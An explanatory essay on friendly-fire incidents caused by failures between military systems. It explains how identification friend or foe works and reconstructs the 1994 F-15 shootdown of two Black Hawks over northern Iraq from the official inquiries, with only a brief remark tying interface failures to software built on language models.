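# Friendly-fire incidents caused by failures between military systems, and their lessons for language models

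## How armed forces tell friend from enemy, and where one system depends on another

Friendly fire, or fratricide, occurs when a force attacks its own or allied people or equipment in the belief that they are hostile. It caused 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and casualty surveys from the Second World War and Vietnam suggested that 15 to 20 percent may be normal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, found military writers' long-standing estimate of about 2 percent of casualties unrealistic.

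On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office, the pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, and all 26 people aboard died. In March 2003 a US Army battery of Patriot surface-to-air missiles destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming directly at the battery. Less than two weeks later Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

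All of these forces had equipment for recognising friends. Many of the failures occurred between systems, where information was missing, wrong, or misinterpreted. Software in which other programs act on a language model's output also depends on information passing between systems, so the military record, which includes long public inquiries, may hold lessons for it.

### A question and a reply by radio

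Radar shows that something is there, but not whose it is. Since the Second World War air forces have filled the gap with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange between an interrogator, which sends a coded question, and a transponder, which sends a coded reply. The American version in service in 1994 and 2003 was the Mark XII. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes how it works:

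1. A radar detects an object. The interrogator's antenna sits with the radar antenna and points the same way, because a question sent in all directions would reveal only that some friend was somewhere in range.
2. The interrogator transmits its question at 1.03 gigahertz. In the plain, unencrypted modes the question is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them carries the meaning: 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2, 8 for Mode 3.
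3. The aircraft's transponder recognises the question and replies at 1.09 gigahertz. Two framing pulses mark the start and end of the reply. Between them lie up to twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 2¹² or 4,096 possible replies.
4. The interrogating side processes the reply. If it is valid, a mark appears on the display, at the bearing where the radar was pointing.

In the unencrypted modes, anyone who transmits the right pair of pulses gets a reply that reveals the aircraft's position, and anyone who records or guesses a good reply can try to pass for a friend. Mode 4 therefore encrypts the exchange. Its question opens with four timing pulses, followed by up to 32 more that show the question comes from a friendly interrogator. The transponder ignores any question that fails this check. This protects the aircraft, but GAO notes that no friendly response appears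 unless both ends hold compatible codes.

| Mode | Form | What a valid reply supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain, 32 codes | The aircraft is using the general code for friends in that operation |
| 2 | Plain, 4,096 codes | It is one particular aircraft, if the code matches the day's orders |
| 3 | Plain, shared with civil air traffic control | Which flight it is, military or civilian; weak evidence of whose side it is on |
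| 4 | Encrypted | With high confidence, a friend holding a current code |
| 5 | Encrypted, successor to Mode 4 | The same, with stronger cryptography |

Some American documents of the 1990s, including GAO's review, use Roman numerals for these modes, I to IV. Mode 5 came later. Asia Times reports that a Pentagon programme office required all systems to convert to it by June 2020.

### What silence can mean

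A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* calls such systems "really just friend identifiers". They sort aircraft into friends and unknowns, and another method is needed to identify the enemies among the unknowns.

An enemy aircraft will not answer an IFF interrogation, and neither will a neutral aircraft that holds no military code or an ally that never had the equipment. A friendly transponder may also have failed, possibly with no warning in the cockpit, as British investigators concluded of the Tornado. One side may have loaded the wrong code or none. Terrain may block the signal, since IFF needs a line of sight, and an enemy may jam it. The pilot may also have switched the transponder off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment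 that they had done so over Vietnam because they feared that replying to any interrogation, even a friendly one, would give them away.

If an aircraft doesn't answer an identification query, the chance that it is hostile depends on how often friends fail to answer and on how many friends and enemies are flying. Suppose a hundred friendly aircraft and two enemies are in the air, enemies never answer, and one friend in twenty fails to. Seven aircraft are then silent, and five of them are friends. With fifty enemies instead of two, 55 aircraft are silent, and fifty of them are hostile. A crew that fired on silent aircraft would be wrong most of the time in the first case and right most of the time in the second, even though the equipment and its failure rate are the same. The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1993 that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft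 picked at random is probably friendly, and a missing reply is probably no reason to shoot.

Designers can nonetheless program a machine to treat a missing IFF response as a sign that a target is hostile. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot system of 2003 recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. This criterion is reasonable for missiles, which carry no transponder, but it can't distinguish them from a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed and whose flight path happens to match a missile's.

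These problems were known before the invasion of Iraq. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four US services, appeared three months before the invasion. It called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friends and told commanders to prepare for it not working normally. Its suggestions included different rules for firing and heavier use of data links.

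Mode 5 offers a partial technical remedy. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a "lethal interrogation", a final query before a weapon is fired, which can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby. This helps a pilot who has stopped replying on purpose, but not one whose transponder has no power. An interviewee in Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) said the modern requirement is to have both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before anyone fires, so the lack of a reply is not sufficient grounds to fire.

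### From a radar echo to permission to fire

An attack has four stages: detection, classification, decision and firing. Modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aims them, so most of the mistakes that matter happen before firing.

Detection produces a track, a system's record of one object's position, speed, heading and label. Classification supplies the label. The U.S. Air Force doctrine *Counterair Operations* (2019) sets out three levels of classification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, then what type of craft it is, then what its operator intends. A data link is a radio network over which units share tracks automatically, and the main American one is Link 16. An AWACS is a radar aircraft whose crew tracks other aircraft, warns them of threats and directs them. Rules of engagement are the orders that state when a crew may fire and what it must check first.

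Suppose an AWACS radar picks up an aircraft heading for a defended base. The computer opens a track. The interrogator sends a Mode 4 query and receives a valid reply, and an operator labels the track "friend". A data link carries the track and label to a control centre on the ground, where software merges them with tracks from other radars into one shared picture. The centre sends this picture to a missile battery near the base. The battery's own radar has also found the aircraft, a few hundred metres from the reported position, and its software must match this detection to the shared track. If it treats them as one object, the crew see a friend and hold fire, but if it treats them as two, the crew also see an unknown close beside the friend.

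A small error in either unit's estimate of its own position may be enough to cause that, even if no equipment fails. A system can also lose the link between a track and its label. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that an AWACS may follow an aircraft from takeoff but lose it behind a mountain or when it flies close to another aircraft. When a distinct echo returns, the radar cannot show where that aircraft came from.

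A Patriot battery may depend heavily on information from others. In 1993 the Air Force usually set the rules for Patriot in joint operations, and it wanted positive identification of an enemy before a battery fired. Patriot could not make that identification itself, so batteries relied on higher headquarters for it, over networks that a large battle could saturate.

A crew's rules determine how it treats an aircraft labelled "unknown". The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts defending an aircraft carrier with defending a wide area. A carrier is a single, very valuable target, so in wartime the US Navy presumes an approaching aircraft is hostile unless the aircraft can prove that it is friendly or at least no threat. Fighters defending a wide area can let an intruder through to the next line of defence, so they assume an unknown aircraft may be friendly until positive evidence shows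 otherwise. Ground crews under threat tend to presume that an unknown aircraft is hostile, because they are defending themselves. The same label on the same track can therefore lead one unit to fire and another to wait. A radar operator who sends out "unknown", meaning only "not yet identified", may not know which kind of unit will read it.

### Interfaces and three ways they fail

An interface is any point where one system, crew or organisation passes information or commands to another, including the shared assumptions about what the information or commands mean. This is broader than the usage of engineers, who often apply the word only to plugs and message formats. Examples include the IFF pulse, the code that both ends must load beforehand, the label on a track, the procedure that specifies whom a pilot should call about an unidentified aircraft, and the hand-over of responsibility for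 a flight from one controller to another.

Interfaces fail in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

- **Nothing arrives.** The Black Hawk crews could not hear the F-15 pilots discussing them with the AWACS, because the helicopters were on a different radio frequency. The usual repair is another route for the information, or an alarm that shows the route is dead.
- **Something wrong arrives.** The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example from the Second World War: an artillery observer correctly describes where a target lies relative to himself but misreports his own position, and the guns fire accurately at the wrong place. A second radio would only deliver the error twice. The gunners need a check against an independent source.
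- **Something correct arrives and the receiver misreads it.** An interrogator shows "no valid reply", which is true, and the crew take it to mean "enemy". Better equipment at the sending end does not help. The two sides have to agree on what the message means, and on what it leaves open.

A single event can involve more than one of these failures. For example, a transponder loses power, so the interrogator receives nothing and correctly shows no reply. The operator misreads that as hostile, and the label "hostile" goes out over the data link. The next crew receives the wrong label with no record of how the error began.

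A US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, attributes 45 percent to coordination problems but only 26 percent to mistaking the target. The categories are rough and the incidents were all ground engagements, so the shares may not hold for aircraft. The office judged that friendly fire is usually the last in a chain of mistakes, and that correcting any one of the earlier mistakes may prevent it.

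In a computer simulation of land combat, fratricide disappeared when forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect identification friend or foe (IFF), so either safeguard could compensate for the other. Real safeguards are imperfect and may depend on the same equipment. For example, an air-defense battery that receives both its IFF codes and its picture of the airspace over one radio link can lose both if that link fails.

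### Why approving each system alone is not enough

A separately assured system is one that its owners have tested and approved without the other systems it will work with. This testing is necessary because it finds broken transponders and faulty software. But a team testing an interrogator alone uses a test set that replies according to the team's own reading of the standard. The team building the transponder tests its product the same way. If the two teams read the standard differently, both products still pass, even though they may not work together. Bench tests also don't check whether an officer will deliver the day's codes or whether a crew will know what an unfamiliar symbol means.

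*Combat Identification Systems* (1995), a report by the American government's audit agency, GAO, criticised the US Army and Navy for not fully considering how to integrate the identification systems they were developing independently, at a possible cost of more than $4 billion.

Mode 5 provides the clearest evidence, because the Pentagon put the pieces together and watched. The services were developing their equipment separately, though all of them were building to common NATO and Pentagon standards. In June 2013 they brought it to a two-week exercise off the US East Coast, where American and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties. DOT&E found that a dozen types of equipment and aircraft worked together, among them F-15s and Black Hawks. It also found faults that the separate programmes had not removed:

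- Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, because the services had not all implemented the latest version of the message standard. Analysts had to reconstruct the tracks afterwards by a slow and complicated method.
- Patriot and Aegis, the Navy's shipborne air-defence system, showed deficiencies when interrogating, and both needed to make better use of the last question before firing.
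- Aegis could not come online at the start, because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong.

The details of the interrogation deficiencies are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous they were. The Link 16 fault is easier to understand. A command system could have recorded a friendly aircraft's correct answer without the identification reaching another unit over the link.

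Joint testing also has limits. Twelve types of equipment make up to 66 pairs, and some of those pairs need testing again after every software update. DOT&E wanted Patriot and Aegis to take part in another joint exercise to check the repairs, and expected the next one in fiscal year 2017 or 2018, about four years after the first.

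## The shooting down of two Black Hawk helicopters, 14 April 1994

To protect the Kurds in northern Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Allied aircraft had patrolled this zone for three years when two US Army Black Hawks left Diyarbakir in Turkey on the morning of 14 April 1994. They carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. Two US Air Force F-15s entered the zone about an hour after them to search for Iraqi aircraft. The crew of an AWACS radar plane circling over Turkey were supposed to track every aircraft in the zone and warn the fighters about friendly ones.

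The weather was clear, and the AWACS crew had already spoken to the helicopters by radio. The sources give clock times in different time zones, so the times below are minutes before the missiles hit.

### What the crews knew before they met

Each day's flying order listed the aircraft due to fly, with their times and IFF codes. The order for 14 April included the Black Hawks, with their call signs and a general route into the zone and back. But it had only "as required" in place of their times because, according to GAO, their schedules were uncertain. The flowsheet on the F-15 pilots' kneeboards listed no helicopters and showed the F-15s as the first flight into the zone.

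Better information was available at the F-15s' own base, Incirlik. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, reports that an operations centre there received a schedule of the helicopters' destinations on the evening of 13 April. One destination was Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. No procedure existed for passing such schedules to the staff who wrote the daily order, and nobody told the AWACS crew. Officers from the F-16 squadrons, whose pilots often flew low and worried about collisions, regularly collected helicopter details from the centre, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not.

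The F-15 pilots therefore heard several times that the zone was empty. Their briefing went through the order and the flowsheet. A handwritten sheet of last-minute changes did not mention Black Hawks. When the lead pilot started his engines, the mission director on the ground told him by radio that nothing new had come in since the order. Fifteen minutes before the shootdown, he asked again, this time to the Airborne Command Element, the officer aboard the AWACS who supervised combat operations. The officer replied "negative words", meaning that nothing had changed since the briefing.

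Most of these reports only repeated that one schedule had no helicopter times in it, but to a pilot they would have sounded like separate reports that no friendly aircraft were nearby. This is correlated confirmation, meaning agreement between sources that share inputs, design or errors, and it adds less evidence than it seems to.

The two groups of pilots also had different IFF instructions. The operation used two Mode I codes, 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The F-15 pilots changed to 52 before they entered. The Black Hawk crews stayed on 42. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had ever corrected them.

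The reason emerged in 1995, at the court-martial of an AWACS officer. Army pilots attending as expert witnesses saw the Air Force's copy of the daily order and found in it an instruction to change codes that they had never received. "They were flying on the only code they were given," one of them, Captain Michael Nye, said in Time's *So, Who's to Blame?*. The Army pilots said the second code first reached them five days after the shootdown. (Time calls the two settings frequencies, but they are codes.)

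According to *Engineering a Safer World*, someone on the air staff had introduced the second code about two years earlier. Units at Incirlik got the order on paper, by messenger. The Army helicopter unit at Diyarbakir got it electronically, and its version matched the paper one except for the new Mode I instruction. Each group of pilots followed the order it had, and neither had reason to suspect that another version existed.

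The AWACS equipment also relied on code 42. Seventy-four minutes before the shootdown, the crew programmed the display of the senior director, the officer in charge of the controllers, to show an "H" for helicopter whenever it detected the Black Hawks on that code. This setting was correct over Turkey, but it kept working inside the zone only because the helicopters were still using the wrong code. If the helicopter crews had switched to code 52, as the Air Force expected, the "H" would presumably have disappeared until someone reprogrammed the display.

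Voice radio might have made up for these failures, but the helicopters and fighters could not talk to each other. Aircraft were supposed to change frequency when they entered the zone, but the Black Hawks stayed on the en route frequency. A pilot from the Black Hawks' unit testified that he assumed the AWACS crew would tell him if they wanted him to change (Stars and Stripes, 1994). The commander of the operation later testified that staff had described the arrangement to him as a safety measure, since the helicopters lacked the fighters' type of radio.

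The radios were a second barrier to communication. The F-15s used HAVE QUICK II, which resists jamming by changing frequency many times a second. One Black Hawk had an older, incompatible version. The other had the right radio, but the air staff had refused to supply the cryptographic support needed to synchronise it because some Army helicopters lacked the equipment.

The F-15 pilots could have switched their radios to an ordinary mode. Their orders required this whenever certain aircraft without HAVE QUICK II were flying in the zone, but the list of those aircraft did not include the Black Hawk. Changing frequency alone would not have let the helicopter crews hear the fighters.

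### How the AWACS crew lost the helicopters

The Black Hawk crews called the AWACS as they crossed into the zone, 69 minutes before the shootdown. The en route controller, who handled aircraft going to and from the zone, answered them and labelled their track "EE01", for their call sign, Eagle. The helicopters landed three minutes later at Zakhu, an Army headquarters just inside Iraq, and their radar and IFF returns faded from the AWACS displays.

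The helicopter crews took off again thirty-six minutes before the shootdown and told the controller that they were flying from "Whiskey" to "Lima", the code names for Zakhu and Irbil. He restarted the track, but he did not know which town "Lima" was and did not look it up. Helicopters normally stayed near the border, and he assumed that these would too. After the shootdown he looked for the card that listed the code names and found it in another section of the aircraft. The message had reached him complete and correct, and if he had looked up "Lima", he would have known that the helicopters were heading deep into the zone.

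The en route controller also did not hand the flight over to the controller responsible for the zone. AWACS crews had got used to keeping helicopters with the en route controller because a trip to Zakhu put them inside the zone for only a few minutes. When the F-15 pilots arrived, they reported to a zone controller who had never spoken to the Black Hawk crews.

Nineteen minutes before the shootdown, the helicopters flew into a valley between steep mountains, and the AWACS lost their radar and IFF returns. The Office of Technology Assessment had described this weakness of airborne radar the year before. The AWACS computer kept moving their EE01 symbol across the displays at their last known speed and direction, but the "H" disappeared.

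Seventeen minutes before the shootdown, the air surveillance officer put a large arrow on the senior director's display, pointing to the helicopters' last known position, and a light began to blink on the senior director's console. The senior director did not acknowledge the alert. After sixty seconds the computer removed the arrow and turned off the light, as designed. The surveillance officer then adjusted the radar to detect slower objects.

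The F-15s entered the zone ten minutes before the shootdown. A minute later the en route controller deleted the EE01 symbol, which was the last sign on the displays that helicopters were in the zone.

At his court-martial, the senior director gave two reasons for the deletion. The symbol no longer had a signal attached to it, so the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. The AWACS was also sending its picture over a data link to commanders on the ground, and the crew did not want to send them a false position. He said suspending the symbol would also have been inaccurate, because nobody knew where or when the helicopters had landed. He called dropping it "the most accurate thing for us to do".

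He was on trial when he said this, so it may be partly an excuse. But the worry about the data link is reasonable, and it shows how a crew can do harm while trying to keep a shared picture clean. The symbol showed where the helicopters were and that two friendly helicopters were in the zone at all. The position was out of date, but the helicopters were still in the zone, and the fighters needed to know that. By deleting the symbol, the crew removed both pieces of information from their own displays and from the picture sent to the ground. The mission director, who depended on that picture, could no longer see from it that the helicopters were in the zone, which the AWACS crew had forgotten.

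### The last eight minutes

Eight minutes before the shootdown, the lead F-15's radar detected a slow, low-flying object 40 nautical miles away. The pilot locked on to it and interrogated it in Mode I, looking for code 52. He saw no reply and reported the contact to the AWACS. The zone controller answered "clean there", correctly indicating that he had no radar return at that spot at that moment.

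The pilot then tried Mode IV. His display showed a friendly reply for about one second, then none for the remaining four or five seconds of the interrogation.

He reported the contact again three minutes after his first call, when it was about 20 nautical miles away. This time an AWACS controller answered "hits there", which confirmed only that something was there. If the controller had identified the return as friendly, the standard answer would have been "paint there".

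By then the AWACS was receiving IFF replies from the helicopters. The table combines the accident board's timeline with details GAO took from the board's report and a replay of the AWACS's magnetic tapes.

| Minutes before | What the AWACS displays showed | What the AWACS crew told the F-15 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No return at the reported spot | "Clean there" |
| 7 | Intermittent friendly IFF replies near the spot | Nothing |
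| 6 | The "H" back on the senior director's display | Nothing |
| 5 | More frequent IFF replies | "Hits there" |
| 4 | Continuous IFF replies, intermittent radar returns | Nothing |
| 3 | A new symbol, "unknown, pending, unevaluated", which the en route controller added | Nothing |
| 2 | Fighters and helicopters too close together to tell apart | Nothing |

The Virginian-Pilot (1994), in a chronology drawn from the investigation, puts the first of these replies at five minutes before the shootdown instead of seven. In either case, the AWACS crew had the answer to the pilots' question on their displays before the fighters reached the helicopters. The senior director argued in court that his display had not identified the helicopters as friendly, but that is hard to reconcile with the return of the "H".

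The en route controller chose an honest label, since he had not finished identifying the contact, and he did try to interrogate it. But he and the zone controller each had only part of the information the pilots needed. The en route controller had spoken to two friendly helicopters half an hour earlier, while the zone controller was the one talking to the F-15s.

The Airborne Command Element, an officer with the authority to stop the pilots, also heard their calls, but he believed that the Black Hawks had landed. He had a radar display in front of him but testified that he could not read its symbols. He also expected the pilots to ask him before they fired, as their orders required. The lead pilot announced that he was "engaged", meaning that he was attacking. The officer, who had flown in F-111 bombers, took the word to mean that the fighters were going down for a closer look.

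On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot stated that he had received a positive Mode IV reply. Nine days later he told the accident board that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system. That reply should have made him hesitate, because one second of valid reply ought to count for more than several seconds of silence, unless the interrogator is faulty.

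He also had reason to expect friendly helicopters. The officer who ran the squadrons' weekly meetings testified that he regularly warned pilots that any helicopter they found on radar was probably American, Turkish or from the United Nations. He told them that mountains, procedures and broken equipment could all stop it from identifying itself, and that "It is better to miss a shot than be wrong."

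### The visual passes and the "tally two" call

When electronic identification failed, the rules of engagement required the pilots to identify aircraft by sight. About two minutes before the shootdown, the lead pilot flew down into the valley and passed the helicopters at more than 500 miles an hour, about 1,000 feet to one side. Accounts differ on whether he was 300 or 500 feet above them. He told GAO that he looked for "between 3 and 4 seconds". In earlier testimony he had described three interrupted glances of less than 1.25 seconds each, during which he was also talking on the radio, pulling out a book of helicopter silhouettes and trying not to hit a mountain.

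He decided they were Hinds, the Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides for this trip, which made them look more like armed Hinds. None of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training had shown these tanks. The Army had supplied the training photographs and taken them from the ground, an angle from which fighter pilots rarely see a helicopter.

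The Army had painted six American flags, each two feet by three, on every Black Hawk, with one on each door, one on each fuel tank, one on the nose and one on the belly. It had added the flags on the fuel tanks after soldiers on the ground shot at the helicopters some months earlier. The flags were useful to someone below or beside a helicopter but of little use to a pilot passing above it. When the accident board had F-15 pilots fly past a Black Hawk under the same conditions, the pilots could not identify it or see any of the flags.

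The lead pilot misidentified the Black Hawks as Hinds, but even a real Hind might not have been Iraqi, because Syria and Turkey also flew them. He told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

The lead pilot called out that he had seen two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass, farther away, looked for two or three seconds, and said "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement that they were Hinds. The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two aircraft.

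The two pilots also disagree about the order of the calls. The lead pilot testified that the wingman said "tally two" in answer to his request to confirm. The wingman said he was responding to the lead pilot's call telling the AWACS that they were engaged, and that by then he thought nobody needed his identification any more. The accident board concluded that the lead pilot had reasonably taken "tally two" as a confirmation. The officer who examined the charges against the wingman found it more likely that the "engaged" call had come first. The lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit tape and had not reminded the wingman to switch on his own, so much of the evidence is testimony from men under investigation.

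A clearer phrase would have removed the misunderstanding, but it might not have given the lead pilot an independent second opinion. The wingman told investigators that he had not identified the helicopters as either friendly or hostile. He had expected to see Hinds because the lead pilot had just called them Hinds, and he saw nothing to contradict that. If he had answered "confirmed, Hinds", he would largely have been repeating the lead pilot's judgement. Six months later he testified that he could identify them as Hinds, and the evidence does not show which statement is true.

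The lead pilot told his wingman to arm his weapons, made one last Mode I check, again saw no reply, and fired. His missile hit the rear helicopter, and a moment later the wingman's missile hit the one in front. According to The Virginian-Pilot, someone asked the AWACS crew 45 minutes later to find the Black Hawks, and only then did the crew learn that something might be wrong.

### Why the F-15s showed no friendly reply

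The Air Force's accident investigation board published its report six weeks after the shootdown. In it, the board's president attributed the missing Mode I reply to the helicopters' use of the wrong code. The F-15s were checking for code 52, but the helicopters were sending 42, so the F-15s displayed nothing.

GAO concluded in 1997 that he was mistaken. It relied on a special Air Force task force, which had reviewed the settings the lead pilot said he had used. An interrogator can be set to display every reply in the chosen mode or only those with the chosen code. The pilot had described four interrogations to the board, and the board's report covered three of them. The task force found that on one of those three, the pilot's settings should have displayed any Mode I or II reply, whatever its code.

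The fourth attempt, which the board left out, used the same settings and came when the F-15 was closer to the helicopters and the AWACS was receiving their Mode I and II replies increasingly often. The wrong code may explain a blank display on the other settings, but it cannot explain these two attempts if the pilot described them correctly. GAO repeated its conclusion to a House subcommittee in June 1998.

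This argument is weak because it relies on the pilot's memory. The board's president told GAO that the pilot's statement on the day differed from his later testimony, that this made it hard to tell how many times he had interrogated the helicopters, and that the report had included the attempts the board was certain of. If the pilot misremembered his settings, the wrong code could still fully explain the Mode I failure. But the president could not accept the testimony about the settings and also blame the code for every missing reply. The task force found no other cause, and its analysis was inconclusive about why the F-15s received no reply.

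Mode II might have helped, because the helicopters were sending the correct Mode II codes from the day's order. GAO found that the operation's rules named Modes II and IV as the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft. But in his preflight briefing, the lead pilot had said that he and his wingman would use Modes I and IV.

The Mode IV failure is a separate puzzle, though some accounts confuse it with the other failure. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* (Leveson, Allen and Storey) reports that the F-15s should have received a Mode IV reply regardless of the code. GAO applies that finding only to Modes I and II, and Leveson's book agrees. The difference is important because an interrogator can show a valid Mode IV reply only if the codes match.

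The board could not establish why Mode IV had failed and listed five possible causes:

- The pilots may have selected the wrong interrogation mode.
- The F-15s' interrogators may have been faulty.
- Someone may have loaded the wrong codes into the helicopters' transponders.
- The replies may have been garbled, which can happen when two nearby aircraft answer at once.
- The F-15s may have lost their line of sight to the helicopters from time to time.

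The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the suggestion about the codes. He argued that nothing in the board's report supported it and that the Army crews were clearly not at fault. The head of US forces in Europe agreed, but the board's wording stayed the same, with the objection attached. The one-second reply, if real, also suggests that at least one of the helicopters had the right code loaded, since a transponder with the wrong code should not have produced a valid reply even briefly.

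Equipment tests did not settle the matter. A few days after the shootdown, technicians found that the lead F-15 could interrogate and display Modes I, II and IV. The wingman's aircraft could interrogate in all three but could not display Mode IV replies from the test set. Two Air Force laboratories then took the interrogators apart and reported no problem that would have affected their performance. Pilots who had flown the same two jets just before and just after the shootdown said they had successfully interrogated other aircraft in Modes I and IV.

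One of the helicopters' two transponders was completely destroyed. A Defense Department laboratory examined the remains of the other and concluded that it had been switched on, but could not determine whether it had been fully working. Investigators also re-enacted the encounter with the same F-15s and different Black Hawks, but found no explanation that way either.

The lead F-15's interrogator passed its tests and the surviving transponder had been on, but the Mode IV exchange between them had failed. No one could repeat the exchange because the helicopters had been destroyed. GAO could not determine the cause of the failure either, and *Engineering a Safer World* still describes it as unexplained.

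### What commanders changed immediately

Commanders started making changes the day after the shootdown, well before the board had reported. GAO lists the first ones, and most of them addressed a particular gap in what the crews had known:

| Gap on 14 April | Change |
|---|---|
| The daily order gave no helicopter times | Staff put Black Hawk flight times on the order |
| The F-15s saw no lasting Mode IV reply | Every aircraft needed spoken confirmation of a working Mode IV before entering the zone |
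| Helicopters and fighters could not talk to each other | The Black Hawks got radios that could reach the fighters |
| Pilots passing overhead could not see the flags | Crews painted white stripes on the rotor blades |
| AWACS controllers were unsure who was responsible for helicopters | Commanders defined the AWACS crew's duties more closely |

They also tightened the rules of engagement for Iraqi helicopters and appointed an Air Force colonel whose only job was to command the operation's air forces.

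*Engineering a Safer World* describes how the new arrangements worked. Until the new radios were ready, fighters had to stay on a frequency that the helicopters could hear. Helicopter pilots had to use the zone's IFF codes, listen to its common frequency, and contact the AWACS at least every twenty minutes while airborne. If they could not get through, they had to climb until they could. AWACS controllers had to regularly broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to everyone in the zone.

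The broadcasts were probably the most valuable of these changes, because they did not depend on a pilot asking the right question. On 14 April the F-15 pilots asked about a radar contact and were told only about that contact. A regular broadcast would have told them that two Black Hawks were flying to Irbil, even if the AWACS could no longer detect the helicopters.

Helicopter pilots had already asked for the radio repair. Six months before the shootdown, they complained that fighters kept locking radar on to their helicopters and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters' pilots.

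The new Mode IV check required both helicopters and fighters to show the AWACS that their IFF worked before they entered the zone. This would catch a dead transponder or a missing code, but it would not prove that a fighter and a helicopter could identify each other. On 14 April, the AWACS could receive the helicopters' Mode I and II replies while the F-15s showed nothing. Nobody had found the cause of the Mode IV failure, so nobody could be sure that the new check would detect it.

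## Competing explanations of the Black Hawk shootdown

The unexplained IFF failure cannot by itself explain the shootdown, because the F-15 pilots had several other ways to learn who was in the helicopters. An Air Combat Command official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. Four accounts try to explain which of these mattered and how they were connected. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how far back before the missile launch to look for causes, and therefore on what to fix.

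### The board's chain of events

The accident investigation board had 42 days and heard 137 witnesses. Its president's opinion, which GAO's *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident* reprints, describes a chain that starts at headquarters:

1. The task force running the operation stopped giving its Army and Air Force components clear guidance, so they did not understand who was responsible for what.
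2. The components never fully integrated the helicopters with other flights, and the daily order contained little about them.
3. AWACS controllers did not regard helicopters as an integral part of air operations. They did not routinely monitor them or tell other aircraft about them.
4. On 14 April the controllers did not warn the F-15 pilots.
5. The lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and his wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them.

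The president added that the officer commanding the AWACS mission crew had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. He also found that inconsistent training had left some aircrews with an oversimplified version of the rules of engagement. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, it left out the possibility that an unknown aircraft was lost, in distress or carrying a defector. The Air Force had thought special training unnecessary. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Secretary of the Air Force writing in 1993 that for such missions "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient."

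This account includes causes well above the level of the pilots, and it implies that the fixes are clearer guidance, better training and a single plan for helicopters and fighters. It explains less well why competent people had worked with these gaps for three years.

It also leaves out a duty the pilots did not carry out. The Airspace Control Order, the operation's standing instructions for aircrews, required pilots to report six unusual events as soon as possible to the Airborne Command Element aboard the AWACS. One was any intercept of an unidentified aircraft. The board knew about this requirement and knew that the pilots had read the order. Its senior legal adviser told GAO that the board thought the lapse unimportant because the Airborne Command Element had heard the pilots' calls. The board's report also repeated testimony that the Airborne Command Element had no authority over such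 encounters. That testimony came from a former air commander who had left the post several days before the shootdown, and the people running daily operations had testified to the opposite.

The president wrote that the lead pilot had fired "within the specified ROE" (rules of engagement). *Engineering a Safer World* lists several violations of those rules, including the failure to report and the failure to check for hostile intent. The rules are secret, so outsiders cannot determine whether the pilot broke them. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing two documents, since GAO places the duty to report in the Airspace Control Order. A pilot could have violated that order by not reporting before he fired, even if the rules of engagement allowed him to fire.

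GAO concluded that the information omitted from the accident report would not have changed the board president's account of the chain of events, and the Defense Department agreed. But GAO thought a fuller report might have prompted more questions about the pilots and the Airborne Command Element, and so might have affected the discipline that followed.

### Two crew failures and no wider problem

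The Secretary of the Air Force also appointed a special task force to examine whether the shootdown was an isolated incident. More than 120 people spent over 30,000 hours on the review. In September 1994 they reported that the shootdown did not indicate a larger Air Force problem. They said the AWACS crew had performed badly by not building and passing on an accurate picture of the airspace, and the F-15 pilots by misidentifying their target.

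Both findings are correct, and both call for better training. The task force recommended retraining and recertifying every AWACS crew in the Air Force, and cutting the time crews spent deployed to 120 days a year. By August 1996 the Air Force had also increased the number of AWACS crews from 28 to 40. The breadth of these remedies suggests that the failure was not confined to one crew.

The AWACS crew's preparation also suggests a wider problem, because another crew prepared the same way might well have made the same mistakes. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that the crew had one simulator session instead of the required two, and that three of the senior people missed it. The simulator's list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. The zone controller had qualified two months earlier and had never done the job, which AWACS guidance at the time suggested giving to the least experienced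 controller.

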